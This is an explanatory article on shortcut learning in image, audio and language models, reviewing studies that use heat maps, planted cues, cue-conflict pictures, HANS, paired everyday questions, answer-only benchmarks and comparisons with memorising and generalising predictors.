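Some image models turn a picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar lists count as similar. These models don't produce a score for "horse" that can be divided among the pixels, so the researchers used a variant of LRP that divides the similarity of two pictures among pairs of patches, one from each picture. They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to accompanying text. Much of the similarity between two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from text printed on both images.

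The researchers also studied programs that detect faulty products by comparing them with pictures of good ones. The table shows how the models did before and after a change that made the cue less useful. The first four rows give accuracy, and the last two give the F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Model | Task | Cue | Change | Before | After |
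|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP | COVID-19 | printed text | X-rays from one source only | 88.6% | 75.2% |
| CLIP | eight kinds of truck | logo | logo on every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | sixteen kinds of fish | people | only pictures with people | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | sixteen kinds of fish | people | only pictures with people | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| D2Neighbors | factory defects | fine pixel detail | smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.80 |
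| PatchCore | factory defects | fine pixel detail | smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The logo test is stronger evidence than the fish test because it changed only the logo. Two models whose maps showed no reliance on the logo, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, lost at most 0.3 points. When the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy on pictures with logos rose to 85.0%. These results are good evidence that CLIP used the logo. The fish test replaced one set of pictures with another, which may have been harder. A network trained with labels also lost two points on it, so part of the larger losses may not come from a shortcut.

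The COVID-19 figures come from a small test. The classifier correctly classified every X-ray from one source, a large collection without COVID-19 cases, but wrongly flagged 40% of the 25 negative X-rays from the other source.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training methods than to the data. Reading text in pictures helps CLIP match them to captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same picture, and a person in the middle is enough for that. More training pictures would not necessarily remove either tendency.

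### Planted shortcuts

In the studies so far, nobody knew in advance which cues the models used. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue, confirming that the model relies on it, and checking whether the heat maps show it.

Anders and colleagues did this with handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, one per digit, and in each case coloured about 20% of the pictures of that digit. They then coloured every test picture to see whether each network had learned the colour. SpRAy found most of the planted cues. Its separability score was high for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9, and five of those networks had learned the colour, with accuracy below 30% on coloured pictures and 98 to 99% on uncoloured ones. The high score for 1 was close to a false alarm, because the colour affected that network comparatively little. SpRAy also missed at least one cue, since the network for 8 often misclassified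 coloured digits as an 8 but had a score close to zero.

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in recordings of emotional speech by adding a cough at a random moment to every "happy" recording. The coughs raised the model's AUC for recognising happy speech from 0.761 to 0.943.

To explain a decision, they cut the recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silenced different combinations of pieces and noted the model's score each time. They then fitted a simpler model, a random forest, to predict the score from the pattern of silences. How much each piece mattered to this prediction gives a kind of heat map over time. This map located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, so a piece with a cough usually ranked above a piece without one.

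This is a good result, but a cough is an easy kind of cue because it is short and separate from the words. The researchers tried only one explanation method on the coughs. They expect such explanations to expose the problem to a developer who doesn't know about it, but they didn't test that with people.

In other experiments, Bolaños and colleagues found that an explanation method's ranking can depend heavily on how it is graded. A common check is to remove the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and see how far the model's score falls. On recordings of drum hits, the Kernel SHAP method ranked first by this check, but last when graded on how well it located the drum hits the model had to count.

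### A harder test for SpRAy

Delzer and Bender set SpRAy a more difficult task in their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Many methods for correcting a model need to know which training pictures contain the misleading cue. People rarely have such labels, so Delzer and Bender tried to get them from SpRAy and compared them with the truth. They used five datasets:

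| Dataset | Intended feature | Misleading cue | Usable labels from SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | brightness of a small square | brightness of the background | both versions |
| CelebA Smiling | smile | opacity of a watermark | symmetric version only |
| CelebA Blond | hair colour | gender | neither version |
| Camelyon17 | cancer in tissue | colour cast, which differs by hospital | asymmetric version only |
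| Follicles | layers of cells around an ovarian follicle | size of the follicle | yes (one version) |

The researchers used Follicles, a medical collection of about 1,500 pictures, unaltered. For each of the other four datasets, they made a symmetric and an asymmetric version, each with 1,000 pictures. In the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, 490 of the 500 smiling faces had a bold watermark and 10 had a faint one, and the proportions were reversed for the other 500 faces. In the asymmetric version, the smiling faces were still split unevenly, but half of the other faces had a bold watermark and half had a faint one. Each group of 10 exceptions had 8 pictures for training and 2 for validation.

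The models relied on the cues to different degrees. On symmetric Squares, the model got 97.5% of the validation pictures right but only 51.1% of those in a test set where the cue didn't help. The hair colour models relied less on gender, which is more complicated to recognise in a face.

Delzer and Bender computed relevance in the inner layers of each network, ran SpRAy's clustering steps and plotted the results as clouds of points. Programs meant to find groups in these clouds almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the cluster boundaries by hand.

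On Squares, the labels were nearly perfect. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy assigned a bold watermark to 30 of the faces that weren't smiling, and only 6 of these labels were right. About 96% of the labels were correct over all 1,000 pictures, but labelling every smiling face "bold" and every other face "faint" would have been right 98% of the time while finding none of the exceptions. In asymmetric Camelyon17, one class was split evenly between the two hospitals. Between 64% and 72% of the labels in that class were right, compared with about half for guessing.

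Several things made the task hard. Ten pictures may be too few to form a recognisable cluster, especially if they have little else in common. The watermark was in every picture and varied continuously in opacity, unlike the copyright tag on the horse pictures, which was either there or not. Gender shows in many features of a face at once. SpRAy also sometimes grouped pictures by other features, such as a black bar that covered part of a few Camelyon17 images. For CelebA Blond, it often grouped them by background colour.

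The last kind of failure is ambiguous. Delzer and Bender compared SpRAy's groups with the cue they had chosen, but the model may have used others too. If background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their small sample, the model may have learned it, and SpRAy would have found a real strategy. They had no labels to check this. The asymmetric watermark is a clearer failure. The model relied heavily on the watermark, since it was right on only 1% of the test pictures in its worst group, yet SpRAy still gave no usable labels.

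Even the successes required many attempts. The choice of layer mattered most. A middle layer worked best for Squares, and one of the last layers worked best for most of the others. Heat maps that looked sensible did not reliably produce good clusters, while less readable ones sometimes did. Delzer and Bender knew what to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have reached the same results.

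### Heat maps that ignore the network

A more basic objection is that some heat maps may contain little information about the network. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and computed the heat maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change. For some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, the maps barely changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in any picture. Such a map can look convincing because people expect a good classifier to rely on the object.

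Other methods passed the test, including maps of plain gradients, on which sensitivity analysis is based, so the objection applies only to particular methods. Researchers can also guard against it within a study by explaining the same input for two different models. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with their two horse classifiers, and only one classifier's maps highlighted the tag. Bolaños and colleagues explained the same recording for two models, one trained with the added coughs and one without them. The most important part of the recording was the cough for the first model and the word "great" for the second.

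A heat map that changes with the model can still be misleading. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that someone can alter a network to make its heat maps arbitrary without changing its predictions. This is the main reason to edit the input as well, since the effect of removing a tag from the input doesn't depend on any heat map.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on planted cues and tested whether explanation methods, including heat maps, would reveal this to someone who didn't know what the cue was. The methods did poorly, especially with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model did not use.

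Heat maps can, however, reveal shortcuts that researchers did not anticipate. SpRAy led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the padding around aeroplanes, which they had missed when reading the maps one by one. Kauffmann and colleagues could see the reliance on printed text without knowing each X-ray's source, which is needed to compare accuracy by source. Delzer and Bender had not planned the black bar or the background colours.

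These cases show that heat maps can reveal a cue nobody suspected, but not how often they do, because nobody counts the shortcuts that stay hidden. Tests with planted cues give a better idea of how often, and in those tests heat maps missed cues even when the researchers knew what to look for. A set of heat maps with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weak evidence that a model uses no shortcuts.

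### Cues in the same pixels as the object

Heat maps show only where relevance lies, so they can't separate cues that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and shape of a red 7. For the same reason, they can't separate a follicle's size from its other visible features.

Sometimes a more detailed map is enough. In their digit experiment, Anders and colleagues kept the relevance of each pixel's red, green and blue parts separate, where most researchers would have added them up. Kauffmann and colleagues divided relevance by frequency, which separates fine detail from broad shapes. In ordinary maps, the D2Neighbors detector seemed to respond mostly to the real defects, with some relevance scattered over the background. The frequency maps showed that this background relevance came from fine detail unrelated to the defects. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths such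 detail away, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

*Concept-based* methods analyze the network's internal neurons. In deeper layers, a group of neurons may respond to something a person can name, such as a mouth or a watermark. *Concept relevance propagation*, which Delzer and Bender used to compute relevance for SpRAy, can pass relevance through only selected groups of neurons. It produces a separate heat map for each group, so two concepts that occupy the same pixels can appear in different maps.

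Another method represents a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. Researchers collect pictures with the concept and pictures without it, record the values of the neurons in one layer and find a boundary between the two sets. The *concept activation vector*, *v*, is perpendicular to this boundary. The model's sensitivity to the concept is

*S* = ∇*f*(*a*) · *v*,

where *a* is the list of neuron values and ∇*f*(*a*) lists how fast the output rises with each of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the output rises at rates of 2 and 1, and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). Then *S* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so a step of 0.1 in the direction of the concept raises the output by about 0.2. The vector could stand for redness or size as easily as for a watermark.

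This method requires examples of the concept, so someone has to suspect the cue first. The vector can also fail to capture the concept accurately. Anders and colleagues computed one for a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas, a kind of flute, and retrained the network to ignore that direction. The heat maps still marked parts of the pattern as relevant. The researchers suspect that the pattern varied too much between pictures, or that their examples did not represent it well.

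*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a method that divides a layer's activity into several parts that may each correspond to a concept. One part matched the Chinese characters on the cartons and distinguished affected pictures from unaffected ones with an AUC of 0.909. Parts that corresponded to a shortcut usually also contained some legitimate evidence, so the method did not fully separate the two.

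## Test inputs that separate a shortcut from the intended solution

Researchers can choose inputs on which two strategies lead to different answers, much as Pfungst did when he asked questions whose answers nobody present knew. Such inputs can show whether a classifier recognises a cat by its shape or by its fur, which an ordinary heat map can't. These tests need only a model's outputs, so they also work on commercial systems that outsiders can't inspect. Experimenters can make two cues point to different answers, weaken one cue and measure the loss of accuracy, or remove the evidence that a valid solution needs.

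### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They first tested the networks on pictures with little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on outlines. But the networks had learned from photographs, so they may have failed because these pictures were unfamiliar.

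The researchers therefore made pictures that look more like photographs but contain contradictory cues. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to put elephant skin on a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used network, assigned a probability of 71.1% to "tabby cat" for the original photograph and 63.9% to "Indian elephant" for the repainted one.

The full test has 1,280 such pictures in sixteen categories. The networks' *shape bias* is

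*n*<sub>s</sub> / (*n*<sub>s</sub> + *n*<sub>t</sub>),

where *n*<sub>s</sub> is the number of pictures a network assigns to the category of the shape and *n*<sub>t</sub> the number it assigns to the category of the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks had 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, its shape bias rose to 81%. The same design can therefore acquire either preference, depending on its training data.

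The formula leaves out every picture that a network assigns to some third category. Suppose a network gives the shape answer for 300 of 1,000 pictures, the texture answer for 500 and another answer for 200. Its shape bias is 300/800, or 37.5%. A network that gave 3 shape answers, 5 texture answers and 992 others would also score 37.5%.

Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of their pictures seemed hard to recognise for both people and networks. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often convolutional networks gave the shape or texture answer for these pictures. When the networks could choose from all their categories, they gave the shape answer for an average of 4% of the pictures and the texture answer for 21%. When they could choose only from the test's preselected categories, the averages were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages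 into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all categories and 40% with the preselected ones, so the result depends heavily on which answers the experimenter allows.

A rising shape bias can also mean that a network is getting worse at recognising textures. As Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of networks' weights from 32 bits to 2, accuracy fell but shape bias on the conflict pictures rose. In a separate test with pure shapes and pure textures, the networks became less sensitive to both.

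That separate test gives each cue its own score, the average of 1/*r* over all pictures, where *r* is the rank of the correct category in the network's list of answers. If the correct category comes first, second and fourth for three pictures, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. A standard ResNet-50 showed almost no preference on this test, with texture making up 0.49 of the two scores combined, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. But the test measures how well a network can use a cue that appears alone, which need not be the cue it relies on when both are present. The researchers also used different categories for each cue, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture. They checked the test partly by whether it confirmed their expectations about which training methods increase the use of shape, and those expectations could be wrong.

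### Sentences made from the same words

The conflict design also works for language. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using *heuristics*, simple rules that work on some inputs but not all. They wrote a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three of them:

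| Heuristic | The premise implies... | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

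These rules are attractive because they usually work. The models trained on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The lexical overlap rule applies to 2,419 of these pairs and gives the right answer for 2,158.

HANS contains 30,000 pairs, and the heuristics give the right answer for exactly half. A model that followed them would score 50% overall, the same as guessing, so the scores on the two halves matter more than the average. The four models included BERT, which was then one of the best language models. They were nearly always right on the half where the heuristics were right, but mostly scored below 10% on the other half. Crowd workers scored 75% on one half and 77% on the other, so they found the test difficult but showed no sign of using the heuristics.

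Some of the models may have been unable to tell who did what to whom, though McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely for BERT, which had done well on other tests of grammar. They also retrained the models with 30,000 extra pairs like those in HANS, and most then did very well on it. When they left some kinds of sentence out of the extra pairs, the results were mixed. BERT handled some new cases but got 0% on passive sentences that imply the hypothesis, probably because none of the passives in the extra pairs did, so it seems to have replaced one shortcut with another.

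### Changing one fact

HANS compares two groups of sentence pairs, whereas *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two versions of each question. The paper starts from a question that spread on social media in February 2026, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most language models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. A model that answers "drive" may have taken this into account, or it may just favour driving. If the errand is changed to buying a gift card at the car wash, a model that took the need for the car into account should switch to "walk", while one that just favours driving will still answer "drive".

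Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that a model chooses to drive when the hidden condition applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> the probability that it does so when the condition is gone. The model's *selectivity* is

*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>.

A model that always answers "drive" gets every question of the original kind right, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0.

The main test, CORE-100, contains 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by one or a few words. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which is light enough to carry. The researchers kept a pair only if human raters preferred opposite actions for the two questions. They asked ten models each question seven times, using the model versions available in July 2026. The table shows five of the models.

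| | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the usual kind of question but came fourth in selectivity. All ten models applied a condition that no longer held more often than they missed a condition that did hold. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which questions to keep.

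The average *p*<sub>A</sub> was 0.73 on questions like the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination, compared with 0.92 to 1.00 for other conditions. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models that reveal the probability of each answer. They compared trips to the car wash with trips to a coffee shop using log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive), which is positive when walking is the more probable answer. In every model, this value fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations, and it was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that gave driving the higher probability for a car wash 100 metres away. But it favoured walking only slightly even for a coffee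 shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to change its answer.

The researchers conclude that the condition influences the decision but doesn't determine it. A model whose curve slopes but stays below zero still gives the right answer at every distance, so the slope alone isn't an error. But the slope suggests that the model reached the right answer at 100 metres by adding up two influences, and that a stronger influence towards walking could have reversed the answer.

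Automated grading can also distort these results. When a language model grader was told which hidden condition a pair was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on the versions without that condition. When it was not told the condition, it agreed with the answer key on all 480 answers.

### Weakening one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises several objections to the cat-and-elephant pictures. Style transfer copies colours and bits of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the network receives much more texture than shape. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed the objects' outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

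They instead weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy a network lost. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Using a 6 × 6 grid also disrupted the shapes of the object's parts, which they call local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

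Twenty people and various networks classified 800 photographs into sixteen categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose a category from a list. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
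| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture, but nearly three quarters when the finer grid broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture, though modern training can considerably reduce this reliance on local shape.

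The comparison isn't quite even. The researchers measured that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so a larger loss from shuffling is partly to be expected. This is less of a concern because they report similar patterns with other alterations, including a blur that removes more texture. Kim and colleagues object that the method doesn't fully account for low-level texture.

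Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces, which may cause a network to make errors. Some modern training methods expose networks to pictures with missing or rearranged parts, so the better-trained ResNet-50 may have become robust to such damage without relying less on local shape. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so they may not represent harder pictures.

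In a second experiment, Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for different fields. To compare tasks with different numbers of categories, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and the original pictures give 1:

(accuracy on altered pictures − chance) / (accuracy on originals − chance).

If chance is 10% and accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the result is 0.5. On everyday photographs, networks lost the most accuracy from shuffling. On most of the medical datasets, they lost a lot when colour was removed, though not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing away texture reduced accuracy much more on aerial and satellite pictures than in the other fields. A network's reliance on a cue therefore depends on its task as well as its design, so a claim about ImageNet networks can't be assumed to hold for medical ones.

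### Why the two designs can disagree

The titles of the two studies contradict each other, but their measurements can both be right. Suppose a network adds up evidence and picks the category with the most. Texture contributes 3 points to a category and shape contributes 2:

| Picture | Points for cat | Points for elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0 | cat |
| Cat with elephant skin | 2 | 3 | elephant |
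| Cat without texture | 2 | 0 | cat |
| Cat without shape | 3 | 0 | cat |

This network always follows texture when texture and shape conflict, so its shape bias in a conflict test is 0%. In a suppression test, it loses no accuracy when either cue is removed, because the other is enough. The suppression test measures whether the remaining cues are enough, not which cue the network follows when they disagree. A network can pass it and still use the suppressed cue in every ordinary picture, as the invented "horse or tag" rule does.

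Which test to use for a particular shortcut depends on what might go wrong. A hospital that wants to know how a model will perform when a scanner stops printing text on its X-rays needs to test it on images with the text removed. If the worry is that misleading text could outweigh visible signs of disease in the model's diagnosis, researchers need images in which the text and the visible signs point to different diagnoses.

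### Answers without the question

Researchers can also remove the information a valid solution needs. If a model still does well, the data must contain another way to get the answer. This is easy to test with multiple-choice questions, because researchers can delete the question and leave only the choices.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) showed three language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) only the answer choices from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each. The models' majority vote was correct 83% of the time on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

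A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may be using a shortcut, or it may have inferred the question from the choices. Given the choices styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it worked out that the question is probably about recycling. Balepur and colleagues therefore also asked the models to guess the missing question, and a language model judged whether the guess meant the same as the original. They counted a shortcut only when the answer was right and the guess was wrong. This reduced the figure for TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. The figure was 12% for MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, and 31% for HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

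The judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the 271 items they checked, so these percentages are approximate. The filter also can't distinguish a model that inferred the question from one that remembered it. The researchers found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, and a model that had seen a question in training could recall it from the choices. The filter would count that model as having inferred the question, so the share of items it can answer without doing the intended work may be higher than 6%.

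The shortcuts had little visible effect on ordinary scores. Ten models given the complete questions were not consistently more accurate on questions with shortcuts than on the rest, and removing the questions with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking. These results are only weak evidence that the models did not rely heavily on the shortcuts, because the two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty.

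### Diagnoses from silence

Deleting the evidence is especially informative when the remaining input should contain almost nothing useful. In *All I Hear is Noise?* (2026), Jouaiti and Ma tried this with five collections of recordings that researchers use to develop diagnostic tests. They used speech-detection software to find the parts of each recording where nobody was talking, joined those parts, and trained classifiers on them. They trained other classifiers on the full recordings, then tested all the classifiers on people whose voices were not in the training data.

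The table gives weighted F1 scores, averaged across categories in proportion to their size, for one of the three ways of describing the sound. For UCLASS, which contains only people who stutter, the task was to identify where the recording was made.

| Collection | Task | Full recording | Non-speech parts | Non-speech parts after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | dysarthria (impaired speech) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
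| DAIC-WOZ | depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Speech helped the classifiers detect Parkinson's disease, but for dysarthria and depression they did at least as well without it. Background noise or differences between microphones could explain the dysarthria and depression results, and the drop in performance after noise reduction fits that explanation. The UCLASS result shows that the parts of a recording without speech can reveal where someone made it, which becomes a shortcut if patients and healthy people are recorded in different places.

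There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. About three quarters of the people in the depression collection were not depressed, so a classifier that never diagnosed depression would score about 0.66. TORGO has only fifteen speakers, so a fifth of them is only three people. With another description of the sound, the MDVR-KCL score for non-speech parts rose from 0.52 to 0.87 after noise reduction, which is hard to explain except by the small number of speakers or a side effect of the processing. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they haven't identified the cues. Non-speech parts might also contain breathing or other sounds related to the illness.

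### Available is not the same as used

The classifiers trained on silence show that the recordings contain a shortcut, but a model trained on the full recordings might not use it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) makes this point in general and explains why researchers can't test for a shortcut simply by giving a model trained on complete inputs only part of one. If the model's answers stay the same, it may rely on that part alone, or it may just be reacting oddly to an unfamiliar kind of input.

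A better test keeps the shortcut in place and changes the evidence. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this for natural language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A model given only the hypothesis got 70% of the answers right on SNLI, a standard dataset, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the label in them. A model given both the premise and the hypothesis got 91%.

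The researchers chose examples that a simple model or the hypothesis-only model had answered correctly, since these were the most likely to contain clues. They then rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. In one example, the hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. They changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara and kept the hypothesis the same. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer, which was now wrong.

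On 600 edited examples, half of them from a related task, the model given the full input usually changed its answer correctly. Its accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of change, but only 42% for the eighth, in which the edit made a hypothesis that had been possible follow from the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that success on partial input suggests a model might be ignoring the rest but doesn't prove it. A comparable test for the clinical recordings would put the background noise from healthy people's recordings behind patients' voices and check whether the diagnosis changed.

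Failure on partial input doesn't rule out a shortcut either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some easy patterns are visible only in the full input. The lexical overlap rule in HANS is one of these. It compares the words of the two sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can't use it.

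## Comparing a model with strategies written out as formulas

The image of a cat with elephant skin shows which of two cues a network follows when they disagree, but the network's answer is only a category. On some simple tasks, researchers can write each *candidate strategy* as a formula that gives an exact probability for every input. They can then compute how close a model's probabilities are to those from each formula, even if the model matches none of them perfectly.

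### Two ways to predict a coin

Suppose a model learned from sequences of coin tosses, each from one of two coins. The first coin lands heads 20% of the time and the second 80%. The model then sees ten tosses of an unknown coin, six of them heads, and has to give the probability that the next toss is heads.

One strategy is to infer which of the two training coins produced the tosses. Six heads and four tails are more likely with the second coin by a factor of

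(0.8<sup>6</sup> × 0.2<sup>4</sup>) / (0.2<sup>6</sup> × 0.8<sup>4</sup>) = 16.

If the two coins were equally likely beforehand, the second now has a probability of 16/17, and the predicted chance of heads is 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2, or about 0.765. Another strategy is to assume that the coin could have any chance of heads, with all values equally likely at first. The best prediction comes from adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the count, which gives 7/12, or about 0.583.

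*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of strategy a *memorising predictor* and the second kind a *generalising predictor*. Both update their probabilities correctly after each toss. They differ only in which coins they give any probability to.

If every future coin is one of the original two, no predictor can beat the memorising predictor. But if a fair coin lands heads 52 times in 100 tosses, the memorising predictor gives a probability of 0.80 for the next head, because it assumes that every coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. The generalising predictor gives 0.52. So if the designers wanted a model that can handle any coin, the memorising predictor is a shortcut that no test with the original coins would expose.

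### Relative distance

Let *h* be the model's predictions, *M* those of the memorising predictor and *G* those of the generalising predictor, and let *d* measure the distance between two sets of predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues first compute

*r* = (*d*(*h*, *G*) − *d*(*h*, *M*)) / *d*(*G*, *M*),

and then rescale it to get the *relative distance*, (*r* + 1)/2. This is 0 for a model that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for a model that matches the memorising one.

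Suppose the model gives 0.62 after the six heads in ten tosses. If *d* is the plain difference between probabilities, the model is 0.037 from the generalising predictor and 0.145 from the memorising predictor, and the two predictors are 0.181 apart. So *r* is about −0.60 and the relative distance is 0.20, which puts the model a fifth of the way from generalising to memorising. For their urn and classification tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues instead used the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With that measure, the relative distance in this example is 0.19.

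As with conflict tests, the choice of inputs matters. After five heads in ten tosses, both predictors give exactly 0.5, so this input can't show which one a model resembles.

The relative distance can also hide a poor match. A model that gives 0.30 after six heads is far from both predictors, but its relative distance is 0, the same as if it matched the generalising predictor. With some distance measures, the formula gives values below 0 or above 1, which Wurgaft and colleagues set to 0 or 1. A relative distance therefore means little without the absolute distances, which they also report.

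### How training changes the strategy

The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on three tasks that require *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a rule from examples in its input without changing its weights. The first task is like the coin example, but with urns that contain balls of 8 to 16 colours. In the second, the model sees pairs of inputs and outputs and must infer the linear rule that connects them. In the third, it must label an item that also appears earlier in the sequence, in a slightly altered form. The number of urns, rules or labelled items in the training data, called *task diversity*, ranged from 4 to 4,096.

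Models trained on few tasks ended up close to the memorising predictor, and those trained on many ended up close to the generalising one. With an intermediate number of tasks, the models first resembled the generalising predictor and then moved towards the memorising one during training, which made them worse at tasks they had not seen.

The memorising predictor nearly always makes smaller errors on the training data, so error reduction alone doesn't explain why networks generalise first. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that training also favours simple strategies, and that this preference matters most early in training, before much evidence has accumulated.

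### Loss against complexity

They treat training as if it were a choice between two hypotheses. Let *η* be the logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorising predictor after *N* training steps. Their formula is

*η* = *γN*<sup>1−*α*</sup> Δ*L* − (*K*<sub>M</sub><sup>*β*</sup> − *K*<sub>G</sub><sup>*β*</sup>) ln 2.

Δ*L* is the generalising predictor's loss (its average error) on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. *K*<sub>M</sub> and *K*<sub>G</sub> measure the complexity of the two predictors. The first term grows with training, but more slowly than the number of steps if *α* lies between 0 and 1. The second term stays fixed. The predicted output of the transformer is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with weight 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*η*</sup>) on the memorising predictor and the rest on the generalising one.

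In theory, the complexity of a strategy is the length of the shortest program that carries it out, which nobody can compute in general. The researchers estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and stored data with four standard compressors and taking the smallest result. A memorising predictor becomes more complex as task diversity grows because it has to store every training task, whereas the generalising predictor for coins or urns only has to count outcomes.

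Suppose *γ* is 1, *α* is 0.5, Δ*L* is 0.02 and the complexity term is 4:

| Training steps | Loss term | *η* | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 40,000 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
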